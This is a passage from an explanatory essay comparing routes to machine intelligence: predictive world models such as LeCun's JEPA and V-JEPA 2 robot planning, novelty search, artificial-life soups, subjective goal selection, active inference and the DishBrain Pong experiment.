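But the experiment tested only one model trained on one narrow kind of text, so it doesn't show that predictors can't learn maps. The model must have learned a good deal about the city's streets to give sensible routes, and an accurate map would have improved its predictions much more if the training journeys had included many more detours. The result suggests that a predictor's world model will be most accurate where the training data often test it, which is a reason to use very large and varied data.

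### Pachocki's thesis

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, thinks the intelligence of current systems comes from training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, on a very large body of data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) describes this training as the source of what developers' various methods are mostly doing, which is "harnessing the intelligence coming from a much simpler and less interpretable process". Pachocki therefore wants developers to track progress by log-perplexity, the average negative log-probability that a base model assigns to each token of unseen text. He also published OpenAI's figures, which *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed two days later.

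Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to tasks.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that log-perplexity covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture". Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, quantified this for open-weight reasoning models. He estimates that among models whose base models predict equally well, scores on a general capabilities index still rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

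If better prediction were the only thing that made models more capable, that figure would be close to zero. Pachocki's claim is weaker, and he could say that scores rise without any change in log-perplexity because developers are getting better at harnessing the same underlying intelligence. The improvement at fixed perplexity also includes the effects of imitating chosen examples and giving models more time to think, so we can't attribute it all to reward. To decide whether reinforcement learning mostly harnesses what a base model has learned, researchers need to find out what the base model could already do. They need the same information to test the added-signal claim.

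### LeCun's alternative: predict less detail

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, agrees that machines should learn mostly by prediction, and has compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake. But he thinks language models predict the wrong thing. In an interview quoted in Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), he argued that a system that tries to predict every detail of the future will fail because the world is too unpredictable. He also said language models are limited to text and can't predict the consequences of their actions.

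His point about detail is the more convincing of the two. A kitchen robot can usefully predict that a plate will fall if it lets go, but no model could predict the exact position of every soap bubble. A model that generates video still has to place each bubble somewhere. The claim about language models is too strong, because a language model that writes a program and correctly predicts its output has predicted a consequence of its own action. The claim is more plausible for physical tasks such as folding clothes.

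LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A neural network, the encoder, turns each input into a list of numbers called a representation, and the system predicts these representations instead of pixels. The encoder can then leave out details that are too unpredictable to be worth keeping.

The best-known example is V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained at Meta with LeCun. Training works as follows:

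1. The program cuts a video clip into small blocks, each 16 pixels square and two frames long, and removes some of them.
2. The encoder converts the remaining blocks into representations.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these along with the locations of the missing blocks, and predicts the missing blocks' representations.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder sees the whole clip and provides the right answers.

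In symbols, training minimises

$$\left\| P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \right\|_1$$

where $x$ is the clip with blocks missing, $y$ is the full clip, $\Delta$ marks the missing places, $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor and $\bar{E}$ is the slow copy. The vertical bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, taken over the missing blocks only.

If the encoder gave every block the same representation, the predictions would always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2 avoids it by setting the slow copy's weights to a running average of the encoder's past weights, and never adjusting them directly to make the copy's outputs easier to predict. This works in practice, though a constant representation would still give a loss of zero. A newer method, LeJEPA, explicitly rules out the constant solution by adding a term to the loss that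 makes the representations spread out in a bell curve in every direction.

### Planning instead of trial and error

Being able to fill in missing video doesn't enable a system to act, so LeCun (2022), a position paper, proposed combining a world model with a cost, which measures how bad a situation is, and an actor, which proposes actions. The agent imagines a sequence of actions, predicts the outcome and its cost, and changes the sequence to lower that cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that every module is differentiable. The agent can therefore calculate how a small change in an action would affect the predicted cost without carrying the action out. For example, a robot that predicts it would drop a tall stack of plates might carry half of them instead. Planning takes time, so the design also has a faster mode that reacts without it. JEPA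 Wiki's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* notes that the agent can train this mode to copy the results of its planning.

The cost is a reward with the sign reversed. Part of it is fixed and corresponds to built-in drives. Another part learns to predict the fixed part's future values. In slides for a colloquium, LeCun (2022) calls this second part "equivalent to a critic in RL", meaning a value function. LeCun's agent therefore pursues something very like reward. He disagrees with the sole-signal claim because most changes to the agent's weights would come from errors in predicting the world. His design is compatible with the looser conjecture of Silver and colleagues.

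Assran and colleagues tested a simpler version of this idea on real robots. They first trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images, with no information about actions. Then they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the position of its gripper in each frame. People controlled the arm remotely, but the training data didn't include what task they were attempting or whether they succeeded. The predictor learned to forecast the representation of the next frame from the current one and the gripper's movement.

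They gave the robot a task by showing it a picture of the result they wanted. The system tried hundreds of possible movements in the world model and compared each predicted representation with that of the goal picture. It then generated new movements similar to the best ones and repeated the process several times. The robot made the best movement, took a new picture and planned again. This is still a kind of trial and error, but the trials take place inside the model and don't change its weights.

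The researchers compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded actions. Octo had already trained on over a million robot recordings, and they trained it further on the same collection of robot videos. They then tested both models on robots in two laboratories that didn't appear in the data, giving each model ten attempts at each task in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with planning |
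|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Oddly, the robot picked up and placed the box more often than it grasped it, so the individual percentages probably shouldn't be taken too literally. Planning with V-JEPA 2 still worked much better than imitation, and better than planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Planning each movement took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2 and four minutes with Cosmos. With Cosmos, the robot never succeeded in picking up and placing an object.

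These tasks are short, and people did some of the planning. For picking and placing, the researchers supplied intermediate pictures of the object in the gripper and then near its destination, and the system switched between goals after a fixed number of steps. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. The experiment shows that prediction can produce useful robot behaviour without reward, but not that it is better than reward, because the researchers didn't compare V-JEPA 2 with an agent trained on reward.

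V-JEPA 2 can also predict what people will do. In a test using videos of people cooking, the task was to predict which action would start a second later, out of thousands of combinations of verbs and objects. The right action was among the model's top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action. The previous best system, which used a language model and was eight times larger, scored 27.6%. Predicting the actions required some training on labelled examples, but the encoder had learned from videos and still images without using labels.

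### Newer results from LeCun and his collaborators

In May 2026, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that, under certain conditions, a joint-embedding model must recover the hidden quantities behind its data. For a camera image, these might be the position of a plate and the brightness of the light, which together determine what the camera sees.

LeJEPA trains its encoder to give similar representations to two related views, such as neighbouring frames. Suppose that each hidden quantity follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and has a correlation of $\rho$ between the two views. If a number in the representation is a mixture of a linear function of the hidden quantities, a quadratic one and so on, with shares $w_1, w_2, \dots$ that add up to 1, its correlation between the views is

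$$w_1 \rho + w_2 \rho^2 + w_3 \rho^3 + \dots$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, a linear function gives a correlation of 0.9 between the two views, while one that is half linear and half quadratic gives 0.855. Any distortion lowers the correlation, so the best encoder recovers the hidden quantities exactly, apart from a rotation or reflection. An agent can then plan in the learned space as well as it could with the true quantities, as long as rotating the space doesn't change the planning costs.

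Klindt and colleagues also proved that, in the class of worlds they considered, this guarantee holds only for Gaussian quantities, which excludes the position of a drawer that is nearly always either open or shut. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to quantities such as a robot's joint angles, which return to their starting value after a full turn. For these quantities, the Gaussian isn't always the only distribution that works, but the representation should match the shape of the quantities. According to *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026), distances in the learned space are physically meaningful only if the training data cover a wide enough range of situations. So the proof gives a reason to expect prediction to produce world models in favourable cases, but it doesn't show how close a real kitchen is to such a case.

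Predictive models have also improved in practice. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, October 2026) describes a model that learns to predict the next representation and imitate recorded actions at the same time, then uses the imitated actions as candidates for planning. Its success rate was 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, compared with 28.6% for earlier joint-embedding models, and 46.2% on long tasks, compared with 10.9%. It also planned 32 times faster. *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several world models that work at increasingly long timescales, which might eventually replace the intermediate pictures that people supplied to V-JEPA 2. Later in October, LeCun and Balestriero posted a study in which, according to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026), they claim that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size.

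The advantage may well come from predicting representations. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a study of video models which found that training them to predict, rather than to reconstruct their input, makes their internal states useful for choosing actions.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has shown much less. Tech Times reports that it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, about a month before Silver's company raised slightly more for the opposite approach. Tech Times also reports that AMI Labs had roughly a dozen people and no product in June. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still calling language models a dead end in July. By September, AMI Labs was keeping its progress largely secret, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

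### Can a predictor choose what to do?

Silver and colleagues' main objection was that prediction gives a system no way to choose between actions. The robot experiments partly answer this objection. The robot needed only a world model, a picture of the goal and a measure of distance to choose its movements, and none of the training used reward. A person had to supply the goal, but the picture contained very little of what the robot needed to know, and most of the rest came from prediction.

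A language model can get its goal from the prompt. If a text begins with a request for a recipe without eggs, the most likely continuation is a recipe without eggs, so the model carries out the request by predicting the text. This works only to the extent that the prompt makes good answers likely. If a prompt looks like a beginner wrote it, a good predictor will continue it with a beginner's mistakes, and lowering the loss further will make it reproduce those mistakes more faithfully. Developers continue training models after pretraining partly because better prediction doesn't automatically lead to better advice.

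A planner can do better than the examples it learned from, so the other part of the objection, that imitation can't go beyond its data, doesn't fully apply to it. A recording of a failed grasp is a poor example to copy, but it shows what happens when a gripper closes in the wrong place, and a planner can use that to grasp correctly. V-JEPA 2 learned from failures as well as successes and did much better than the imitator, although its million hours of video may have helped as much as the planning did.

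A planner still relies on its training data to predict what its actions will do. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because most movements in the training data were smaller. In one reaching test, the movement the model rated best was in the right direction but only about half as long as it should have been. The robot could correct an error like that by looking again after each step. In unfamiliar situations the errors are likely to be larger, and a planner that compares hundreds of options will tend to pick those whose results the model overestimates. To correct such errors, the robot has to try things and see what happens, as Silver and colleagues say. It could learn from those attempts without reward, by updating its predictions, but it would still need a way to decide which attempts were worth making.

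## The case for self-organisation without a fixed goal

People gave the kitchen robot its goal by rewarding it for cleanliness, and gave LeCun's planners theirs by supplying a cost function or a picture of the desired outcome. Some researchers think this skips the most important part of intelligence, which is how anything comes to have goals at all. They hold that agents and their goals form together through interactions that nobody directs, and that no objective set in advance can capture this process.

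### Goals that form along with the agent

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that the usual definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve many kinds of goals, applies only once someone has separated the agent from its environment and given it a goal. In their view, "general intelligence never starts with solving a problem but much earlier", when the problem itself takes shape. A universal goal that included every other goal wouldn't help, because anything the agent did for some goals would harm others, and it would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

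Suppose five strangers move into a house with one kitchen. At first nobody cares about the recycling. They get in each other's way, argue, and settle some of the arguments by habit or agreement. After a few months they have a rota, and one of them has become the person who knows about recycling and is annoyed when the others get it wrong. Her role and her goal both developed from these arguments. Some disagreements remain, and a sixth housemate might disrupt the rota and lead to new roles.

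Weinbaum and Veitas call this kind of process individuation, a term they take from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon. It differs from ordinary self-organisation, in which a system settles into one of the states already open to it, because individuation also changes which states are possible. For example, the housemates could argue about the rota only once they had one. Weinbaum and Veitas call individuation that never reaches a final state open-ended intelligence, and their main example is natural evolution.

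The idea is very broad. Weinbaum and Veitas say that even rivers, galaxies and weather systems show a limited form of intelligence, and they concede that their concept "can never be spoken of clearly". It is hard to think of an observation that would count against it. They also say it complements the usual definition rather than replacing it. Someone could therefore agree with them about where goals come from and still believe that, once an agent has a goal, it learns everything else from reward.

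### Goertzel and Hyperon

Ben Goertzel used to define intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) quotes at length from a talk in which he credits Weinbaum with making him reconsider. He now sees an intelligent system as a self-organising network in which a goal may arise, guide behaviour for a while and then dissolve as another replaces it. This matches his own experience, since he often redefines or abandons his goals while pursuing them.

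Goertzel (2015) applies this view to the dangers of AI in *Superintelligence*, a review of Nick Bostrom's book of the same name. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might devote itself to making paperclips. Goertzel replies that we can infer little about what is likely from what is possible in principle. He expects a real AI to develop through contact with people and the physical world, and thinks a mind that grew up this way would be very unlikely to keep such a stupid goal. In his view, the paperclip maximiser is a problem only for AI built to maximise a fixed reward.

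This argument removes only some of the danger, because if a system loses its goals as it develops, it can lose good goals as well as foolish ones. Goertzel thinks an AI free to modify itself would probably stop pursuing the goals its makers gave it, and he accepts that it could learn the wrong lessons from people. He disagrees with Bostrom mainly about how likely this is to end in disaster, and he says nobody knows enough to estimate the odds.

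Goertzel also considers the reply that any behaviour can be described as maximising something. He grants that this may be mathematically true, but compares it to Ptolemy's epicycles, the extra circles that let astronomers fit the planets' movements to a model with the Earth at the centre. With enough additions, such a description will fit, but it doesn't explain much. Like Glukhov's point about entrepreneurs, this comparison is a fair criticism of the explanatory claim but not of the conjecture about machines.

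Hyperon is Goertzel's attempt to build a system along these lines. It is a redesign of his earlier OpenCog software and combines many methods instead of relying on one large neural network. It stores knowledge in a network called the Atomspace. Programs for reasoning, memory, language and learning, written in a special language called MeTTa, work on this network. The designers want the system to pursue both goals that it represents explicitly and goals that arise from its own dynamics, and eventually to improve its own code.

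In practice this approach mixes several ideas, including reinforcement learning. Goertzel wrote in 2015 that OpenCog was far more goal-driven than any human being, and he hoped the goals its programmers supplied would help self-organisation get started. The 2023 paper sets out a design and development plan for software still under construction and discusses possible early demonstrations, so it gives little evidence about whether the approach works. Goertzel spent much of the early 1990s building self-organising systems that recognised patterns, and says they were intriguing but led to no practical applications. He wondered whether they were simply too small.

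### When an objective misleads

A more practical argument against fixed goals is that aiming at a goal can be a bad way to reach it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. To escape, you first have to push your fingers further in. A learner rewarded for each millimetre its fingers moved outwards would learn to pull, and so would stay stuck. Lehman and Stanley call an objective deceptive if following it leads away from the steps that would achieve it.

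They tested this with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot, using six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm tried many networks, copied the ones with the highest scores, and made random changes to the copies, sometimes adding neurons or connections. In one version of the experiment, a robot's score (its fitness) depended on its straight-line distance from the goal when it finished, with shorter distances scoring higher. The maze had dead ends close to the goal, so robots that got stuck there scored better than robots partway along the correct route.

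In the other version, called novelty search, the score had nothing to do with the goal. It measured how different a robot's behaviour was from what the search had already produced:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the robot's behaviour, $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones, and dist measures the difference between two behaviours. In the maze, a robot's behaviour was the place where it finished, and dist was the squared distance between two places. Suppose $k$ is 3 and many robots have already finished in a dead end. Another robot that finishes there, 1 unit from each of its three nearest neighbours, scores 1. A robot that reaches an empty corridor, 10, 20 and 20 units from its nearest neighbours, scores (100 + 400 + 400) / 3 = 300. The algorithm will therefore make more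 robots like the one in the corridor, even if the corridor leads away from the goal.

Lehman and Stanley ran each version 40 times on a medium maze and a hard one. As a check, they also ran a version that chose at random which robots to copy.

| Robots selected by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
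| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average, while selecting for closeness needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, selecting for closeness was no better than selecting at random.

The designers could have chosen a reward that didn't mislead the search, such as 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else. But every robot would have scored 0 until one reached the goal, so selection until then would have been random, and random selection solved the hard maze only 4 times. Distance measured along the corridors would have worked much better, but to calculate it the designers would need to know the way through the maze. That's easy for a small maze, but nobody knows the route to general intelligence, so nobody can measure distance along it. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective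 is, the less useful its guidance tends to be. The pebble collector had the same difficulty, because small improvements in picking up pebbles didn't lead towards founding a company.

Novelty search works less well when robots can keep reaching new places without getting through the maze. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, robots could wander off into endless empty space, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for selection by closeness to the goal. The walls had helped by making it impossible to keep finding new places without learning to navigate. The designers had also helped by choosing to compare robots by where they finished. When Lehman and Stanley compared robots only by how close they finished to the goal, so that two robots on opposite sides of it could count as the same, novelty search solved the original hard maze in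 11 of 40 runs.

Novelty search also has an objective. It gives each robot a novelty score and favours those with high scores, much as an intrinsic reward would. The experiment is good evidence against measuring progress towards a distant goal in the obvious way, but it doesn't show that learning can work without a score.

### Worlds with no objective

Researchers in artificial life have tried to do without a score altogether. They build a simulated world in which programs or creatures can survive and copy themselves, and let it run.

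In Tierra, from the early 1990s, programs competed for space and processing time on a virtual computer. Its creator, Thomas Ray, started it with a hand-written program that could copy itself. Random changes produced parasites, which used other programs' copying code. Programs that resisted the parasites followed, as did parasites of the parasites. In PolyWorld, simulated animals with small neural networks began to flock and forage, though nobody had programmed or rewarded either behaviour. But innovation slowed in both worlds. A later world, Geb, passed a statistical test for open-ended evolution, but according to Lehman and Stanley it still didn't seem to approach the diversity or complexity of nature.

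In *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter*, Gregor and Besse (2021), working at DeepMind, wanted to start with more capable components. They built a world from neural networks, one at every point of a grid of up to 400 by 400, each typically with 16 hidden units. A network could exchange signals with other networks, push and pull chemicals, and produce enzymes that turned one chemical into another and released energy. With enough energy, it could copy its weights, slightly changed, into an empty neighbouring cell. It died if it ran out of energy or reached a maximum age.

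Groups of similar networks appeared, and Gregor and Besse call these groups species. In several runs, two species shared an area for a long time. In one run, the networks had moved the chemicals around, leaving some areas with less than others, and a different species lived in the areas with less. Gregor and Besse also tried a version in which nothing needed energy to stay alive, but a network could overwrite others that had less energy. Networks that collected energy soon spread because they could copy themselves more often.

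These are interesting results about ecology, but they involve very little intelligence. Each network's weights stayed fixed during its lifetime, so it couldn't learn from experience. Gregor and Besse hope that large groups of cells will eventually design better groups, but in their experiments single cells reproduced, using a copying action that the programmers had built in. They say the missing part is a general learning rule that each network could use during its life.

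*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes programs that came to copy themselves without the researchers building in copying. The researchers filled a "soup" with random 64-byte strings and treated them as programs in a very simple language, in which a program can change its own code. At each step, the computer joined two strings, ran the result as one program, and separated them again. At first almost nothing happened, because most bytes weren't instructions. But in 40% of runs, self-copying programs appeared and took over within 16,000 rounds. The researchers could detect this by compressing the soup, since a soup full of copies compresses to a much smaller size than a random one. No self-copying programs emerged in runs with another language, SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction.

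Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) found in *BFF* that interaction between programs is not a good way of discovering self-replication, although it had seemed to be two years earlier in work by some of the same researchers. They developed a test that recognises a self-copying program as soon as it appears, before it takes over. They then counted how many programs each of several methods went through, on average, before producing one.

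| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs interact in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random programs, using the byte frequencies the soup writes before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random programs, half instructions and half inert bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup did better than completely random programs, but worse than random programs with a sensible mix of bytes. The best mix used a little knowledge of the problem. A byte of 64 can make a program read from its own beginning and write to the beginning of its neighbour, which makes exact copying easier. The advantage remained when the researchers changed about one byte in 200 at a time instead of drawing whole new programs. A program still had to interact with others to spread and take over.

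A self-organising system can produce something impressive without being a good way of searching for it, so its results need to be compared with blind chance. In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2025), *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas said that intelligence comes along with life, because anything that copies itself among other living things will benefit from making predictions. That may be right, but so far the soup has only shown how copying can begin, which is far from showing how programs could come to model their surroundings.

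### Agents that choose their own goals

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, takes a position between a fixed reward and no reward. He proposes that an agent should choose its own goals and pursue each one by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for reaching it. He calls the rule for choosing goals a subjective function, because it depends on the state of the agent as well as the state of the world.

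His main proposal is that an agent should pick the goal on which it expects to do better than it currently predicts. At each step, the surprise (known as the reward prediction error) is

$$\delta_t = R_g(s_t) + \gamma \hat{V}_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}_g(s_t)$$

where $R_g$ is the reward for goal $g$ and $\hat{V}_g$ is the agent's estimate of the return from each situation. If we add up the discounted surprises along the way, each intermediate estimate appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and they cancel. What remains is

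$$U_g(s) = V_g(s) - \hat{V}_g(s)$$

or the true value of pursuing the goal minus the agent's estimate of it.

Suppose the kitchen robot can practise wiping the table, juggling plates or folding napkins. It can wipe the table 95% of the time and can't juggle at all, and it estimates both rates correctly. It could fold napkins 60% of the time but estimates only 20%. Ignoring discounting, the differences between the success rates it could achieve and its estimates are 0, 0 and 0.4, so it should practise folding napkins. As its estimate improves, the difference shrinks to zero and it moves on to something else. An agent that maximised a fixed reward for folding napkins would keep folding them indefinitely.

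The difficulty is that the robot would need to know that its estimate for napkins was too low. Gershman says the agent must learn to anticipate which goals will surprise it, but he hasn't yet turned this into a practical algorithm, and he leaves open whether it would work with a very large number of goals.

Gershman also notes that any problem of this kind can be rewritten as an ordinary reward problem by treating the agent's goals and estimates as part of the situation. He defends the separation as more practical, since an agent that has settled on one goal has much less to think about. But a supporter of reward could use the rewriting to argue that the rule that generates the robot's goals is the real reward, since the rule stays fixed while the goals change constantly. Weinbaum and Veitas could also object to the fixed rule, because someone had to set it in advance.

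### Is survival a reward under another name?

A similar objection applies to the artificial worlds. Networks that make more copies of themselves become more common, just as reinforcement learning makes actions with high returns more common. Survival may therefore be a reward, even though nobody specified it as one.

Gregor and Besse argue in response that selection does not act on any single quantity. With a reward for each birth, a predator could earn more by killing its young and having others. A reward for individual survival would fail to account for animals that sacrifice themselves for their group. In their view, some arrangements of matter persist and others don't, and those that persist do so in different ways.

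Their examples show that simple rewards would be wrong, but a defender of reward could always propose a more complicated one. A stronger reply is that success depends on which others are present. If three species behave like rock, paper and scissors, so that each can displace one of the others, no fixed score for each species could predict which will spread, because the answer changes with the population. The score could depend on the whole population, but it would then be little more than a record of what happened. Similarly, Gershman thinks that tracing all intelligence back to natural selection is reasonable but doesn't help much in finding out how intelligence works.

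Survival isn't a reward if a reward is a number that an agent receives and learns from. Nothing in Gregor and Besse's world calculates how well a network is doing or gives the network a score. An intelligent creature that arose there would therefore not support the sole-signal claim. It could still fit the explanatory claim, since its abilities might well have helped its ancestors to spread.

The designers still influence the outcome, but through the rules of the world instead of a reward. Gregor and Besse decided that copying uses energy and that certain reactions release it, which made collecting energy an advantage. Such rules may be just as hard to get right as a reward.

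### The gap in ability

The more serious objection is that none of these systems comes close to what trained networks can do. V-JEPA 2 can pick up a cup in a laboratory that was not in its training data, while the most sophisticated behaviour to emerge in the artificial worlds described here is something like flocking or parasitism.

Supporters can reply that the experiments have been tiny. Gregor and Besse had at most 160,000 very small networks, while natural evolution, the one process of this kind known to have produced intelligence, had a planet and billions of years. Size may well matter, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because Tierra and PolyWorld produced a burst of new behaviour and then mostly stopped. It isn't obvious that a larger version would keep going.

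The comparison is also a little unfair, because trained networks learn from huge amounts of video or human writing, while the artificial worlds started with almost nothing. Starting an open-ended process with a language model can narrow the gap. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built in 2025, starts with a coding agent that runs on a language model and can rewrite its own program. Like novelty search, it keeps an archive, so a version with a mediocre score can still become the starting point for a better one. Its score on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. But the system was more likely to build on versions with high scores, so it still had a fixed objective, and most of its ability came from a model that had already learned by prediction.

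Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, doubt that language models can be open-ended on their own, because a model optimised for prediction has no mechanism for generating goals and depends on its prompt for direction. They argue that performance under any fixed purpose eventually reaches a ceiling, and want systems that create new concepts and purposes in response to questions they can't settle. They also give a mathematical argument that a system with fixed rules and a fixed starting point can't generate a history that contains more irreducible information than went into it. For example, if a short program prints a billion digits without any input, the digits contain little irreducible information, because the program is a short description of them.

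That limit is real, but it gives self-organisation no advantage over training. A simulated world with fixed rules is also a program, and its history follows from its rules, its starting state and any random numbers it uses. Hegelich and colleagues accept that the limit also applies to physical systems, and that joining a finite number of agents together doesn't remove it. The limit is also a poor guide to ability. A short program can list every proof in a formal system, given enough time, but the difficult part is finding the interesting ones in the time available.

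## Agents driven by surprise or curiosity instead of outside reward

Gregor and Besse's cells had no score, and they never became very clever. An agent can also compute its own score from how well it predicts events or how much it controls them. Novelty search compared each robot with the others, while the agents in this section rely mostly on their own predictions. Some try to avoid surprise and others look for it.

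### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, such as a cell or a brain, acts to minimise a quantity called variational free energy. Active inference applies this principle to behaviour. An agent can reduce the mismatch between its predictions and its sensations by changing its beliefs or by acting to make the world match its predictions.

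Suppose the kitchen robot hears a crash from the next room. Let $o$ be the observation (the crash), $s$ the hidden state of the world (a plate has broken, or it hasn't), and $q(s)$ the probability the robot gives to each state. The variational free energy is

$$F = D_{KL}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big) - E_q[\log p(o \mid s)]$$

The KL divergence, $D_{KL}$, is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The first term therefore measures how much the robot's new beliefs differ from its earlier ones, $p(s)$. The second term is small when the new beliefs explain the crash well.

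Suppose the robot thought there was a 20% chance of a broken plate, and that it hears a crash 90% of the time when a plate breaks and 10% of the time otherwise. If it hears a crash and keeps its old beliefs, the first term is 0 and the second is 1.86. If it raises the probability of a broken plate to 69%, as Bayes' rule requires, the terms are 0.57 and 0.78, and $F$ falls to 1.35. $F$ can't go lower, because 1.35 is $-\log p(o)$, the surprise of hearing a crash.

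This part of the theory is learning by prediction. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) explains that machine learning researchers use the same quantity, with its sign reversed, to train variational autoencoders, networks that learn compact descriptions of their data.

The robot can't undo a crash it has already heard. To choose what to do next, it estimates the expected free energy of each plan $\pi$:

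$$G(\pi) = -E[\log \tilde{p}(o)] - E\big[D_{KL}\big(q(s \mid o, \pi)\,\|\,q(s \mid \pi)\big)\big]$$

Both averages are over the observations the robot would expect if it followed the plan. The divergence in the second term compares the robot's beliefs after an observation with its beliefs before it, so this term measures how much the robot expects to learn. The distribution $\tilde{p}(o)$ in the first term describes what the robot prefers to observe. Active inference represents preferences as expectations, so a fish "expects" to be in water. The robot chooses the plan with the lowest $G$.

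Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 if a plate ends up clean and 0 if it ends up dirty. We can turn these rewards into preferences by making $\tilde{p}(o)$ proportional to exp(reward). Since exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, the robot "expects" a clean plate with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73%, and a dirty one with probability 27%.

| Plan | Chance of a clean plate | Expected reward | Expected log preference |
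|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub | 90% | 0.9 | −0.41 |
| Rinse | 50% | 0.5 | −0.81 |

Scrubbing is better by 0.4 on both measures. In general,

$$E[\log \tilde{p}(o)] = E[r(o)] - \log Z$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials, here 3.72. Since $\log Z$ is the same for every plan, the preference term ranks plans exactly as expected reward does.

### What remains of the contrast with reward

Silver and colleagues objected that minimising surprise can't direct an agent towards many different goals. A related objection is that an agent that minimises surprise should find a dark room and stay there. Friston answers that animals expect to be fed and warm, and a dark room would soon violate those expectations. This answers both objections, but only because the expectations have the same role as a reward, and evolution or an engineer still has to supply them.

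The second term of $G$ affects the robot's choice, but not always helpfully. If the robot will see how each plate turned out, a washing method that always works teaches it nothing, and $G$ is 0.31. With a method that works 73% of the time, the robot learns something from every plate, and $G$ is 0. The robot would therefore choose the less reliable method, which produces clean and dirty plates in exactly the proportions it "expects". If we multiply the rewards by 10 before converting them, the robot expects clean plates 99.995% of the time and the problem almost disappears, but the robot then behaves much like an ordinary reward maximiser.

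Reinforcement learning researchers also add bonuses for gaining information, so even this term isn't unique to active inference. The clearer difference is that an active inference agent learns by updating its model of the world after every observation, including those it has no preferences about. Like LeCun's planner, it learns mostly by prediction, so its success would not support the sole-signal claim.

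### Neurons that play Pong

If neurons avoid surprise, it should be possible to train them by following their mistakes with unpredictable stimulation. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, tested this with a system called DishBrain. They grew around a million cortical cells, from mouse embryos or human stem cells, on a chip that could stimulate them and record their activity. The chip connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong:

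1. Eight electrodes told the cells where the ball was. The choice of electrode gave its height, and the rate of the pulses, from 4 to 40 per second, gave its distance.
2. Activity in some areas of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down.
3. After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same burst of pulses for a tenth of a second.
4. After a miss, the electrodes delivered pulses at random places and times for four seconds, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

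Each session lasted 20 minutes. The researchers compared the first five minutes with the rest, and included controls such as chips without cells and cultures that received no information about the ball. Only the cultures that played with full information and feedback improved, and by the end they did better than all the controls.

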